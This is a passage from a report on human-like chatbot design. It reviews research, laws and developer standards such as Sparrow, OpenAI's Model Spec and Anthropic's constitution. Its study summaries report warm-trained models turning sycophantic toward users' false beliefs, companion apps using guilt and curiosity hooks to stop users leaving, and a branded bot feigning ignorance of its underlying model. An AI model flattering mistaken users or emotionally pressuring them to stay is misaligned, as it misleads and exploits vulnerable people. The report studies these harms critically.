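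The utility company could rewrite its reply to the customer who had moved house by replacing one kind of empathy with the other. "Moving house stressed me out too" expresses affective empathy, which made the chatbot in the study seem more human but no more useful. "Moving is stressful, and a wrong bill doesn't help" recognises the customer's feeling without claiming to share it. If the result holds outside the laboratory, the company could remove the invented experience without losing anything customers value.

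This finding may not hold, because the participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21, and they judged each version after only two interactions. They also saw nine versions in one sitting, which probably made the differences more obvious than they would be to a customer who sees only one. The abstract reports that personal topics such as relationships strengthened the effects, but in the main analysis topic explained little of the variation, and no difference between any two topics remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

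Even a small increase in trust matters if warmth also makes answers worse. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested whether it does in five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping the facts the same. They trained each model on the rewritten replies, then compared it with the original model on questions with verifiable answers.

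The warm models gave more wrong answers than the original models. Their error rate was higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, which is a better summary than the abstract's range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as adding "I think the answer is London" to a question about the capital of France. Agreeing with users' mistakes is a form of sycophancy, and users who were both upset and misinformed were the most exposed to it here.

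Warmth is the most likely cause. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, those models stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

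Instructing a model to be warm in its system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in one model when users stated wrong beliefs. This matters to companies that rent a model and cannot retrain it. It is less clear how far the results apply to the leading assistants, whose developers may train for warmth and accuracy together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but did not test whether they would help.

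The experiment measured the models' answers, not what people did with them. Together with the results from Kadambi and colleagues, it suggests that warmth could make people trust a system slightly more while making it slightly less trustworthy. Neither study tested both effects with the same users.

### First-person pronouns and voice

First-person pronouns are common and easy to remove, but the evidence that they affect users is weak. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 used a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system". The model answered in text alone or in text and speech. When the model used "I", people rated the information as more accurate and less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested.

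A newer paper, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar comparison involving 1,530 American adults from four generations. Google Research's summary reports no "across-the-board effects" of the first-person singular. Adding speech, however, consistently made the system seem more human and its information seem more accurate, and the generations did not differ in how they responded to speech.

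Xiao and colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they write that "I" and emotive language increase perceived credibility, citing the 2024 experiment among others. Their review also describes a risk to the company. Human-like cues raise expectations, so when a system with those cues fails, users may be angrier and less satisfied than if a plainer one had failed.

These experiments do not settle whether chatbots should use "I", because the alternative they tested was also strange. "The system cannot find your bill" still presents the software as an actor, and few people talk that way. It would often be more natural to leave out the speaker, as in "Your bill isn't in the records for this address", but neither experiment tested that version. A company that wants its product to seem less human currently has better evidence for reconsidering a realistic voice than for banning "I".

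### Relational personas over days and weeks

People may stop noticing a feature after a few conversations, or they may become attached to it. Short experiments can't detect either change. Two longer studies varied a chatbot's persona while keeping the underlying model the same.

In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a commercial chatbot platform, to one of two personas for 18 days in December 2025. One was warm, empathetic and engaging, and the other was concise and neutral. Only the system prompt differed. Users of the warm persona had 24.2% more exchanges with the chatbot than users of the neutral one, 8.1% more separate sessions and 10.6% more time in conversation. They also generated 12.3% more files, such as images and slide decks.

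The percentages sound larger than the underlying change. Judging by the averages in the paper, the warm persona raised exchanges per user from between nine and ten to about twelve. Still, this is the most realistic evidence on how a persona affects use, because these were customers using a real product for their own purposes.

The effect depended on why users started the conversation. Li and colleagues classified them by their opening message, which they typed before the persona replied.

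| Purpose of the first message | Exchanges in the first session | Files created in the first session | Later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a task done | no significant change | no significant change | +12.2% |
| Socialising | +16.0% | no significant change | +49.4% |
| Exploring a subject | +15.9% | +18.7% | no significant change |

For people who came to socialise, the warm persona led to longer first conversations and many more return visits. This could mean that they enjoyed the service more or that they were becoming dependent on it. The data don't show which, and Li and colleagues did not ask users how they felt. A file count also doesn't show that anyone got what they wanted, since a user may generate five images because the first four were bad. One of the researchers works for the company behind the platform.

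In the second study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did ask people how they felt. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the census, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They controlled the chatbot's manner with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its output in one direction. Adding more of the vector made the chatbot more "relationship-seeking", meaning it joked, expressed emotion, claimed personal experiences and showed interest in the user. Subtracting it made the chatbot colder and more formal than the original model.

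Five versions ranged from very cold to very relationship-seeking. The table compares average scores for the relationship-seeking and cold versions, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the chatbot as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Finding the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
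| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Finding the chatbot helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

People found the relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging than the cold ones but no more helpful. The gap in how engaging users found them shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth, because the relationship-seeking versions lost appeal and the cold ones gained it. A company that chooses a relationship-seeking persona based on first impressions will therefore overestimate how much its regular users like it.

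Sadness at the end of conversations, by contrast, increased over the month. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as an early sign of dependence, in which people like something less but want it more. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person developed this pattern.

There is stronger evidence for the level of attachment than for its growth. Sadness increased whichever version participants used, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. It grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, but the difference was small and only just significant (p = 0.045). At the end, all participants could give up some of their own time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did, with no significant difference between the relationship-seeking and cold versions.

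The persona had no measurable effect on users' welfare over the month of conversations. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into one score, and those on loneliness and social connection into another. The difference between relationship-seeking and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations on the first score (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on the second (−0.02 to 0.10). So, on average, the persona did not substantially relieve or cause loneliness among ordinary adults who used it for a few minutes a day. A small group could still have suffered serious harm without measurably changing the average.

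Users' attachment, engagement and wish for future companionship all peaked at a setting halfway between the original model and the most relationship-seeking version. Removing only the most extreme wording from an extremely effusive companion could therefore increase users' attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to that peak.

The cold versions were colder than the original model, so the table shows the difference between two altered chatbots. A company that removes a relational persona and returns to an ordinary assistant should expect a smaller change than the table shows.

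The trial also tested the effects of memory and conversation topic separately from the persona. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, although it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend (+3.0 points). People assigned to discuss emotional and personal matters reported 8.6 points more reliance than those assigned to discuss politics, about three times the effect of the persona. Their emotional health was also slightly worse at the end (by 0.06 standard deviations). Comparison with a separate group who had only one conversation suggests that this difference arose because the political discussions helped a little, not because the emotional ones did harm, but the researchers did not assign people to that group at random.

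Other long trials are less informative about design. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, assigned people to use Replika or do a different activity. This comparison can show the effect of the whole product, but it can't isolate the effect of its name, warmth, memory or constant availability.

### Farewells that keep users talking

Some human-like wording appears when users say goodbye, a moment when it is especially likely to influence their behaviour. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond to these farewells. In three sets of real chat logs, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of all conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones.

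For the audit, GPT-4o played the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six apps, and said goodbye after four exchanges. Two of the researchers then checked whether the app's reply used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, used such pressure, and including it would lower the overall share to 31%.

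Flourish shows that a companion app can do without clingy farewells. The audit does not show that the other companies designed theirs. Several of these apps offer characters for role-play, and a model that has learned from fiction could produce such a farewell without anyone asking for it.

To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies in a fictional app and rated how likely they were to stop using it.

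| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

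Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure, an increase of "up to 14×", is accurate but makes the effect seem larger than it was, because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost no further messages. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

People stayed because the chatbot's promise of "one more thing" made them curious, or because its more forceful replies made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. In 75% of the 250 conversations where participants replied at least once, they said again that they wanted to leave. Many said so politely, even when the chatbot had pretended to grab them.

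The most human-like reply, in which Jessie claimed to need the user, was the least effective at keeping people and among the most likely to drive them away. The promise of one more thing expressed hardly any feeling, yet it was the most effective at keeping people and didn't make them want to abandon the app. A company that relies on complaints, or a reviewer who looks only for claims of emotion, would probably catch the pleading and miss the more effective tactic.

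In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity tactic worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it does not seem to need an established relationship. Pleading might work better on users who have talked to the same companion for months, but these one-off conversations with a stranger could not test that. The measured outcome was also a short delay, not lasting dependence or harm.

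### Human-like descriptions of AI

Companies, journalists and researchers also use human-like language when they write about AI. Critics argue that this language makes the public overestimate what AI can do and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 American readers and found little or no immediate effect.

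Most participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, written in human-like or plainer language. In the human-like version, for example, nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the plainer one nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on 13 outcomes, including whether AI would replace doctors, whether humans might lose control of it and who was responsible when it caused harm. When results for the two technologies were combined, the data favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other.

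Another group read articles warning about catastrophic risks from AI, and their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, so the experiment could detect changes of opinion. The claims a text made about AI affected readers' opinions more than whether its verbs were human-like.

An earlier result is similar, with one possible exception. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which participants chose between human-like and plainer descriptions of AI products. In the first, when the human-like version described the product as thinking or knowing, participants chose it as the one they would personally trust in 56.5% of 642 choices. Other kinds of human-like language had no such advantage, and the second study found no significant differences between the kinds.

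The result from Hou and colleagues weakens the argument that human-like language misplaces responsibility, at least after a single reading. They note that small effects could accumulate over years of headlines. Their experiment also tested descriptions of AI, not a chatbot's own apologies or refusals. A company still has good reasons to describe its product accurately, but it should not expect a rewritten marketing page to change how customers see a chatbot they use every day.

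### Impressions, behaviour and welfare

The evidence is strongest for effects on users' impressions of a chatbot. Five studies, with about 6,900 participants in total, found that at least some human-like features made a chatbot seem more human or more like a friend. These were AnthroBench's validation, the financial adviser experiment by Reani and colleagues, and the experiments by Schimmelpfennig, Kadambi and Kirk and their respective colleagues. The effects ranged from very small to about one point on a five-point scale. Trust was an exception: it depended much more on how competent the chatbot seemed, and in the largest test human-likeness did not affect it.

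There is less evidence about behaviour, and most of it concerns how much people use a chatbot. Warm personas and manipulative farewells both led users to send more messages, including on a live platform with thousands of users. Critics worry most that users will follow bad advice, give away secrets and withdraw from friends, but none of these experiments directly measured whether a human-like feature caused any of these behaviours. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, for example, participants said they felt more comfortable sharing personal information, but the researchers did not measure how much they shared.

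Almost all the evidence that isolates a design feature's effect on welfare comes from that one trial, which found no average benefit or harm after four weeks. The trial did not study children, people in a mental health crisis or people who talk to an AI companion for hours a day. Most reports of serious harm concern these groups, and an average across the general population is very weak evidence about them.

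## Laws and company standards that limit the choice

Governments have begun to regulate chatbots that could pass for people or serve as companions. These laws mostly concern whether users know they are talking to software, and place few limits on what the software may claim about its feelings or its relationship with the user. Some developers set such limits themselves in published standards for their models.

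### Laws on disclosure and companionship

| Law | In force since | Products covered | When to notify the user | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | AI systems meant to interact directly with people | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |
| New York's AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day |
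| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs | If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human; always for known minors | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| China's interim measures on human-like interaction | 15 July 2026 | Services that offer sustained emotional interaction | In the 2025 draft: at first use, at each new login and at signs of over-reliance | Liability for the provider |

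Article 50 covers far more products than the other three laws. It also applies to systems that are not high-risk, and *AI Act*, an overview by the law firm Houthoff, gives a customer service chatbot as an example. The provider must notify users, and a company counts as a provider if it has a system built and puts it into service under its own name. The utility company would therefore probably have to comply for its billing assistant, even though it rents the model.

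The notice that users are dealing with an AI must be clear, but the company can leave it out if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Human-like design makes this exception harder to use. A chat window labelled "billing bot" may qualify, but one where a bot called "Alex" pauses as if typing probably does not. Compliance Kit's *Transparency Obligations under Art. 50 EU AI Act* suggests opening the conversation with "You are chatting with an AI".

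Article 50 does not require later reminders, set separate rules for children or prohibit any particular wording. A one-sentence disclosure at the start of a conversation could satisfy it, even if the assistant later claimed to have found moving house stressful.

Worse cases may fall under Article 5 of the same Act, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits harmfully exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The fines are higher, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. A companion app that pressures a lonely teenager into running up debts might violate Article 5, but a clingy farewell that delays an adult by 80 seconds almost certainly does not.

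The EU postponed some of the Act's other rules shortly before Article 50 took effect. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left the duty to notify users in place. According to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, generative systems already on the market got an extension until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as AI-generated. For borderline cases, companies can consult the European Commission's guidelines and a code of practice, both listed in Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026).

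The New York and California companion laws exempt bots that a business uses only for customer service, so neither applies to the utility company's assistant, but other rules might. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to notify consumers if a chatbot could mislead them into thinking they are dealing with a human. Since 2019, California has prohibited using bots to deceive people about the bots' artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote.

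New York and California define companion chatbots differently. New York's law covers systems that simulate a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A company can check its design for these features. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. That definition may include a general-purpose assistant, even if its developer did not intend it as a companion.

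The California and New York laws also differ on when adults need a notice. In California, a companion that openly presents itself as an AI may not need one, because it would not mislead a reasonable person. New York requires a notice anyway. Someone there who chats from six to ten in the evening should see one at six and another by nine, even if they fully understand what the product is. Neither law's requirements depend on whether repeated notices do any good.

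New York and California both require companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, California also requires companies to report annually on these procedures to its Office of Suicide Prevention. New York's attorney general can seek penalties, while in California a user who has suffered an injury can sue.

New York's law came first and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, has similar provisions on transparency and safety. But California added separate rules for users the company knows are minors. The company must tell them that they are talking to an AI and, at least every three hours, remind them and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to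 engage in sexually explicit conduct.

The rules depend on what a company knows about its users' ages, so a company that never learns them may have few duties. California legislators have since considered a bill to widen the protections. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would change what a company must know about a user's age before the rules apply, and would require companies to prevent their chatbots from producing sexually explicit material for minors or helping them exchange it. A company with teenage users in California should check whether the bill has become law.

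The California Legislature's analysis of the near-final text of *SB 243* (2025) describes the law's purpose as addressing "emotional manipulation risks". Yet neither state's companion law prohibits a chatbot from claiming to be in love, acting hurt or pressing a user to stay. A company could use every manipulative farewell that De Freitas and colleagues tested and still comply with both laws, as long as it gave the required notices and had its self-harm procedure in place. General consumer protection law might still apply, but it doesn't list prohibited phrases either.

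### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's measures come closest to regulating the relationship between user and system. Five government bodies are behind them, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Officials opened a draft for consultation on 27 December 2025 and adopted the final measures on 10 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline.

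In the draft, the CAC told companies not to make it a design goal to replace users' social contacts, control users psychologically or make them dependent, and it prohibited emotional manipulation. A service had to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, let users leave easily and stop promptly when asked. A reply such as "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" would probably have broken the rule on stopping. For minors, the draft required a special mode and a guardian's consent to emotional companionship.

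These were proposals, and a company should check each against the final text before relying on it. The final scope is narrower than the draft's. Tech Jack Solutions reports that it covers only services that provide sustained emotional interaction and leaves out customer service bots and productivity tools. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, confirms that the measures limit how models may behave and make providers liable for noncompliance. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists national security and industry development as official aims alongside the protection of individuals.

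A rule against designing for dependence addresses a harm that a disclosure rule does not, but it is harder to apply. A reviewer can easily check whether a notice appeared, but an increase in return visits, like the one in the Agnes AI trial, does not prove dependence.

### The Sparrow rules

In September 2022, DeepMind published one of the first detailed standards for how a model may describe itself. Several of its 23 rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot, dealt with human-likeness. They barred Sparrow from pretending to have a body, claiming to be human or to have a human life history, building a relationship with the user, or expressing opinions or emotions.

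To train Sparrow to follow the rules, DeepMind asked participants to try to trick it into breaking one rule at a time and to judge whether it had. DeepMind trained a second model to predict these judgments, then used its predictions, along with people's preferences between answers, to train Sparrow further. After this training, Sparrow broke the rules 8% of the time when participants tried to make it do so. That figure covers all the rules, including those on insults and dangerous advice, so it does not show how often Sparrow claimed to have feelings.

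The rules would be easy for a reviewer to apply because each one describes something visible in the text. "Moving house stressed me out too" breaks the rules on emotions and human life history. But the rules would also forbid "I'd recommend the cheaper tariff", an opinion that a customer might want. Later developers kept the rule against posing as a human and a weaker form of the one on relationships, but mostly dropped the flat ban on opinions and emotions.

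### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) shows the change most clearly because it includes sample answers. In one case, a sad user asks how the assistant is doing. OpenAI rejected a reply in which the assistant says it feels down because "cosmic rays have been flipping my bits lately", because the assistant is pretending to have feelings. It also rejected a reply stating that a language model has no feelings, as "not natural or empathetic". The approved answer begins "I'm chugging along as always" and turns the conversation back to the user.

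Sparrow's rules would have allowed the second answer, which OpenAI rejected. The approved answer makes neither a claim nor a denial, but its phrase "chugging along" isn't neutral. It suggests that there is someone having an ordinary day, and a reviewer using the taxonomy by DeVrio and colleagues could label it as personality or embodiment. A company that adopted OpenAI's sample answers might therefore not get a low count of human-like expressions.

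OpenAI wanted the assistant to sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend". It could tell a lonely user that it was sorry and offer to talk, but it was not supposed to say that it wished it could hold them or that talking to them made it happy. If a user said goodbye, the assistant was supposed to say goodbye too, and OpenAI marked even "Is there anything else I can help you with?" as a violation. This rule is stricter than any law in force in Europe or the United States.

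The 2025 version was less consistent about opinions. When asked whether it believed in affirmative action, the assistant could say that it had no opinions on the subject, or it could give an answer phrased as if it had a view, beginning "Hmm, I believe that it's a complex topic" and then summarising both sides. OpenAI treated both answers as compliant because its main concern was that the assistant should not steer the user.

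A year later, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The sample answers from 2025 are therefore good evidence of what OpenAI considered acceptable then, but a team should check the new text before citing them as current rules.

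*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the revision also calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". The release notes copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) attribute this change to the model's wider range of uses, rather than to an attempt to make the system sound less like a person with a job. They also mention new guidance on memory and personalisation, which may affect human-likeness more than the name does. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises part of this guidance as using stored information silently or naturally where possible. A reply that does this may sound more like it comes from somebody who knows the user.

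Mowshowitz found the new version similar in practice to the old one, but objected to the removal of passages on kindness, curiosity and love for humanity, which he considered more than style. Removing them does have an advantage for reducing human-likeness. The 2025 text said the assistant "genuinely enjoys" getting closer to the truth but also marked pretended feelings as a violation, so a developer training a model on both would be giving it mixed instructions.

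Much of this guidance has never bound companies that build on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI ranks instructions by authority and lets these companies override many of the defaults. In one sample from 2025, a company tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the approved answer begins with "No." In another, a company tells a bot named Fred not to reveal that it runs on GPT-4, and in the approved answer Fred says it isn't sure. Mowshowitz reports that the ranking is fundamentally unchanged. Companies cannot override OpenAI's higher-level rules, and separate usage policies prohibit some forms of deception.

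*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, argues against giving ChatGPT a fictional backstory, romantic interests or "fears" of "death", because these would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion. It also acknowledges that ChatGPT apologises more often than intended. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI commits not to optimise its models for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit the user. Outsiders cannot easily check that commitment because it concerns how OpenAI trains its models.

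### Stricter rules for teenagers

OpenAI's rules for teenagers are much closer to Sparrow's. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025) and tightened them in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or "imply that it has feelings or consciousness". ChatGPT for Teens also reminds users to take breaks and repeatedly identifies itself as an AI. It applies to users who give their age as 13 to 17 and to those whom OpenAI's age-prediction system estimates to be under 18.

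Independent testers found that the product often did not meet the standard. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised, but other protections failed and some got worse. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to parents, but the parents received no alerts. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. The missing alerts are a good reason to test a provider's promises about human-like wording too, although they are a different problem from implied feelings.

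### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. The difference matters most for how a model expresses feelings. Anthropic says it does not know whether Claude has anything like emotions. It does not want Claude to hide such states if they exist, though it expects restraint in professional settings. Anthropic does not share the assumption behind Sparrow's rule that any expression of emotion is a pretence.

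Anthropic is stricter about false statements. It wants Claude to avoid even white lies, and it does not let companies instruct Claude to deceive users in ways that harm them. A company can give Claude another name and personality and have it decline to reveal which model it runs on. But Claude should not directly deny being Claude, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. A user can set up a game in which Claude plays a human, because both understand that the statements are fiction.

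Anthropic says Claude should usually keep its views on controversial political questions to itself, but may acknowledge having them. In OpenAI's 2025 sample answer, the model instead says, "I don't have any opinions on that." Both companies want the model to avoid influencing the user, so a deployer who switches between them may see the model express opinions more or less often without any change in political neutrality.

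Anthropic accepts that people will use Claude for emotional support and asks it to provide that support while helping them find other people to rely on. It does not want Claude to encourage use that the person would not endorse on reflection. OpenAI's position on relationships is similar, but Anthropic leaves more of the exact wording to the model's judgment, so reviewers have fewer sample sentences to check against.

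### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The other large developers have published less on this. In its public overview of the Gemini app, Google treats expressions of love or sadness as a known limitation that comes from the training text, and mentions guidelines for how Gemini presents itself. This approach is closer to Sparrow's than to Anthropic's, which is unsurprising because Google owns Sparrow's developer, DeepMind.

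Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires its systems to inform people that they are interacting with an AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, went further in an August 2025 essay, arguing that companies should build AI for people and not to be a person, and should not encourage the belief that it is conscious. Customers could not hold Microsoft to the essay, since it is not a product rule.

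Meta appears to have published no comparable standard for how its assistant may talk about itself. The most detailed evidence of its rules comes from an internal document that Reuters obtained in August 2025. The document allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The case suggests that published standards are useful even when companies do not fully meet them, because nobody outside Meta could object to the rule until a journalist had seen it.

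### One question: "Do you love me?"

Suppose an adult has talked for three weeks to Mia, an invented character in a companion app, and asks, "Do you love me?" The company could let the model answer "Yes, I love you." It could also train or prompt the model to answer "No, I'm only a program", or "I'm an AI, so I can't love you the way a person could. What made you think of it?"

| Law or standard | What it requires in this case | Is "Yes, I love you" allowed? |
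|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The user has learned by the first interaction that Mia is an AI, unless that is obvious | Yes, unless it is part of manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| New York | A notice at the start and at least every three hours | Yes |
| California | A notice if a reasonable person would take Mia for a human | Yes |
| China | Compliance with limits on emotional interaction | Uncertain; the 2025 draft prohibited emotional manipulation |
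| Sparrow rules | No claim to emotions or a relationship | No |
| OpenAI, adults (2025 sample answers) | Warmth without pretended feelings | Not by default, but a role-play or the company's persona may change this |
| OpenAI, under 18 | No romantic language or implied feelings | No |
| Anthropic | No sincere false statement | In fiction that the user has set up; otherwise very doubtful |

In Europe and the United States, the law leaves the choice of wording almost entirely to the company. Mia can legally declare her love every evening as long as the notices appear. A team's lawyers will probably say the wording is legal, but the team will still have to decide whether to use it.

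The standards depend on whether the user means the question sincerely. Reviewers may be unable to tell, and after three weeks in a companion app, the user may not be sure either. "Yes, I love you" is a line of dialogue if the user has written a love story and cast Mia in it, but if the user wants to know whether anybody loves them, it is a claim about the world, and nobody has good evidence that it is true.

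"No, I'm only a program" is legal everywhere in the table, but it fits the developers' standards less well. OpenAI rejected a similar denial in 2025 as unnatural, and Anthropic would probably find it too certain about Claude's inner states. The third answer comes closest to meeting all the requirements because it discloses that Mia is an AI, claims no love and lets the user explain why they asked.

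The company would have much less freedom if the user had sincerely asked, "Are you a real person?" Anthropic's constitution and the Sparrow rules do not allow Mia to answer yes to that question. Under the three Western laws, a yes would contradict the notice that the company has to give, or create the confusion that makes a notice necessary.

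## Deciding which features to keep, limit or remove

Neither the law nor the developers' standards settle most of a chatbot's wording, so a team has to decide for itself which human-like features its product should have. Published advice is often vague. Ferrario and colleagues found works that recommend assessing whether human-like features are "appropriate" but don't define the term.

### Six questions to ask about each feature

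The questions below combine suggestions from several works. Nobody has tested them together, so a team can use them to organise a discussion but shouldn't expect them to settle it.

1. Does the feature state or imply something false about the system? "Moving house stressed me out too" does. "I've found your bill" does not, as long as the system has found it.
2. What does the feature do for the user? A good answer names a benefit the user would recognise, such as learning that an earlier answer was wrong. A longer conversation is not a benefit in itself.
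3. Could a less human-like form do the same job?
4. Who will use the product, and in what state? A joke that amuses one customer may infuriate another who has no electricity.
5. Does the seller gain from the user's attachment? A companion app earns more from subscribers who feel unable to leave. A utility company earns nothing from customers who are fond of its billing assistant.
6. How would anyone notice harm?

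If a feature makes a false claim that users may believe, the team should normally remove it, whatever the other answers are. The main exception is fiction. Ferrario and colleagues describe authors who accept a companion's illusion if users know about it and take part willingly, such as for entertainment. Another author in their review argues that the problem is false beliefs, even if nobody meant to deceive. Whether users hold false beliefs seems the more useful test for a product team, because the team can ask users what they believe, and a mistaken user can be harmed even when the team meant well.

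If the feature makes no false claim, the team can compare it with a plainer version and drop it if the plainer version works just as well. Otherwise, the answers to questions 4 and 5 determine how large the benefit has to be. Akbulut and colleagues recommend weighing a feature's benefits against the likelihood and severity of harm before building it, but they doubt that one method can suit every product. They leave open whether harms should count for more than benefits, and whether the possibility of very severe harm should rule a feature out.

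For products that attract lonely or distressed people, there is a good case for answering yes to both, because a feature often benefits some users and harms others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a companion app's expressions of need slightly please most of its 100,000 users but lead 20 of them to neglect sleep or friends to look after the character. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about an 82% chance of missing all 20, in which case the team would learn only that the feature was popular.

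To answer Question 6, a team therefore needs to find a few people rather than measure an average. Ferrario and colleagues report proposals for companion apps that include automated detection of over-attachment followed by human review, limits on session length for children, and measures of wellbeing instead of engagement. They found no agreement on which results should trigger a redesign. A team has to choose its own warning signs and should do so before launch, because people may defend a feature once it is popular.

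Judging features one at a time can also miss their combined effect. *Mirages* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) compares human-likeness to a portrait, in which no single line makes a face but enough lines together do. A first name, a "hmm" and a remembered birthday might each pass all six questions and still make the system seem like a person when combined. After deciding on the individual features, the team should read some whole conversations and ask the first question again about the overall impression.

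### Remove by default, or judge by function?

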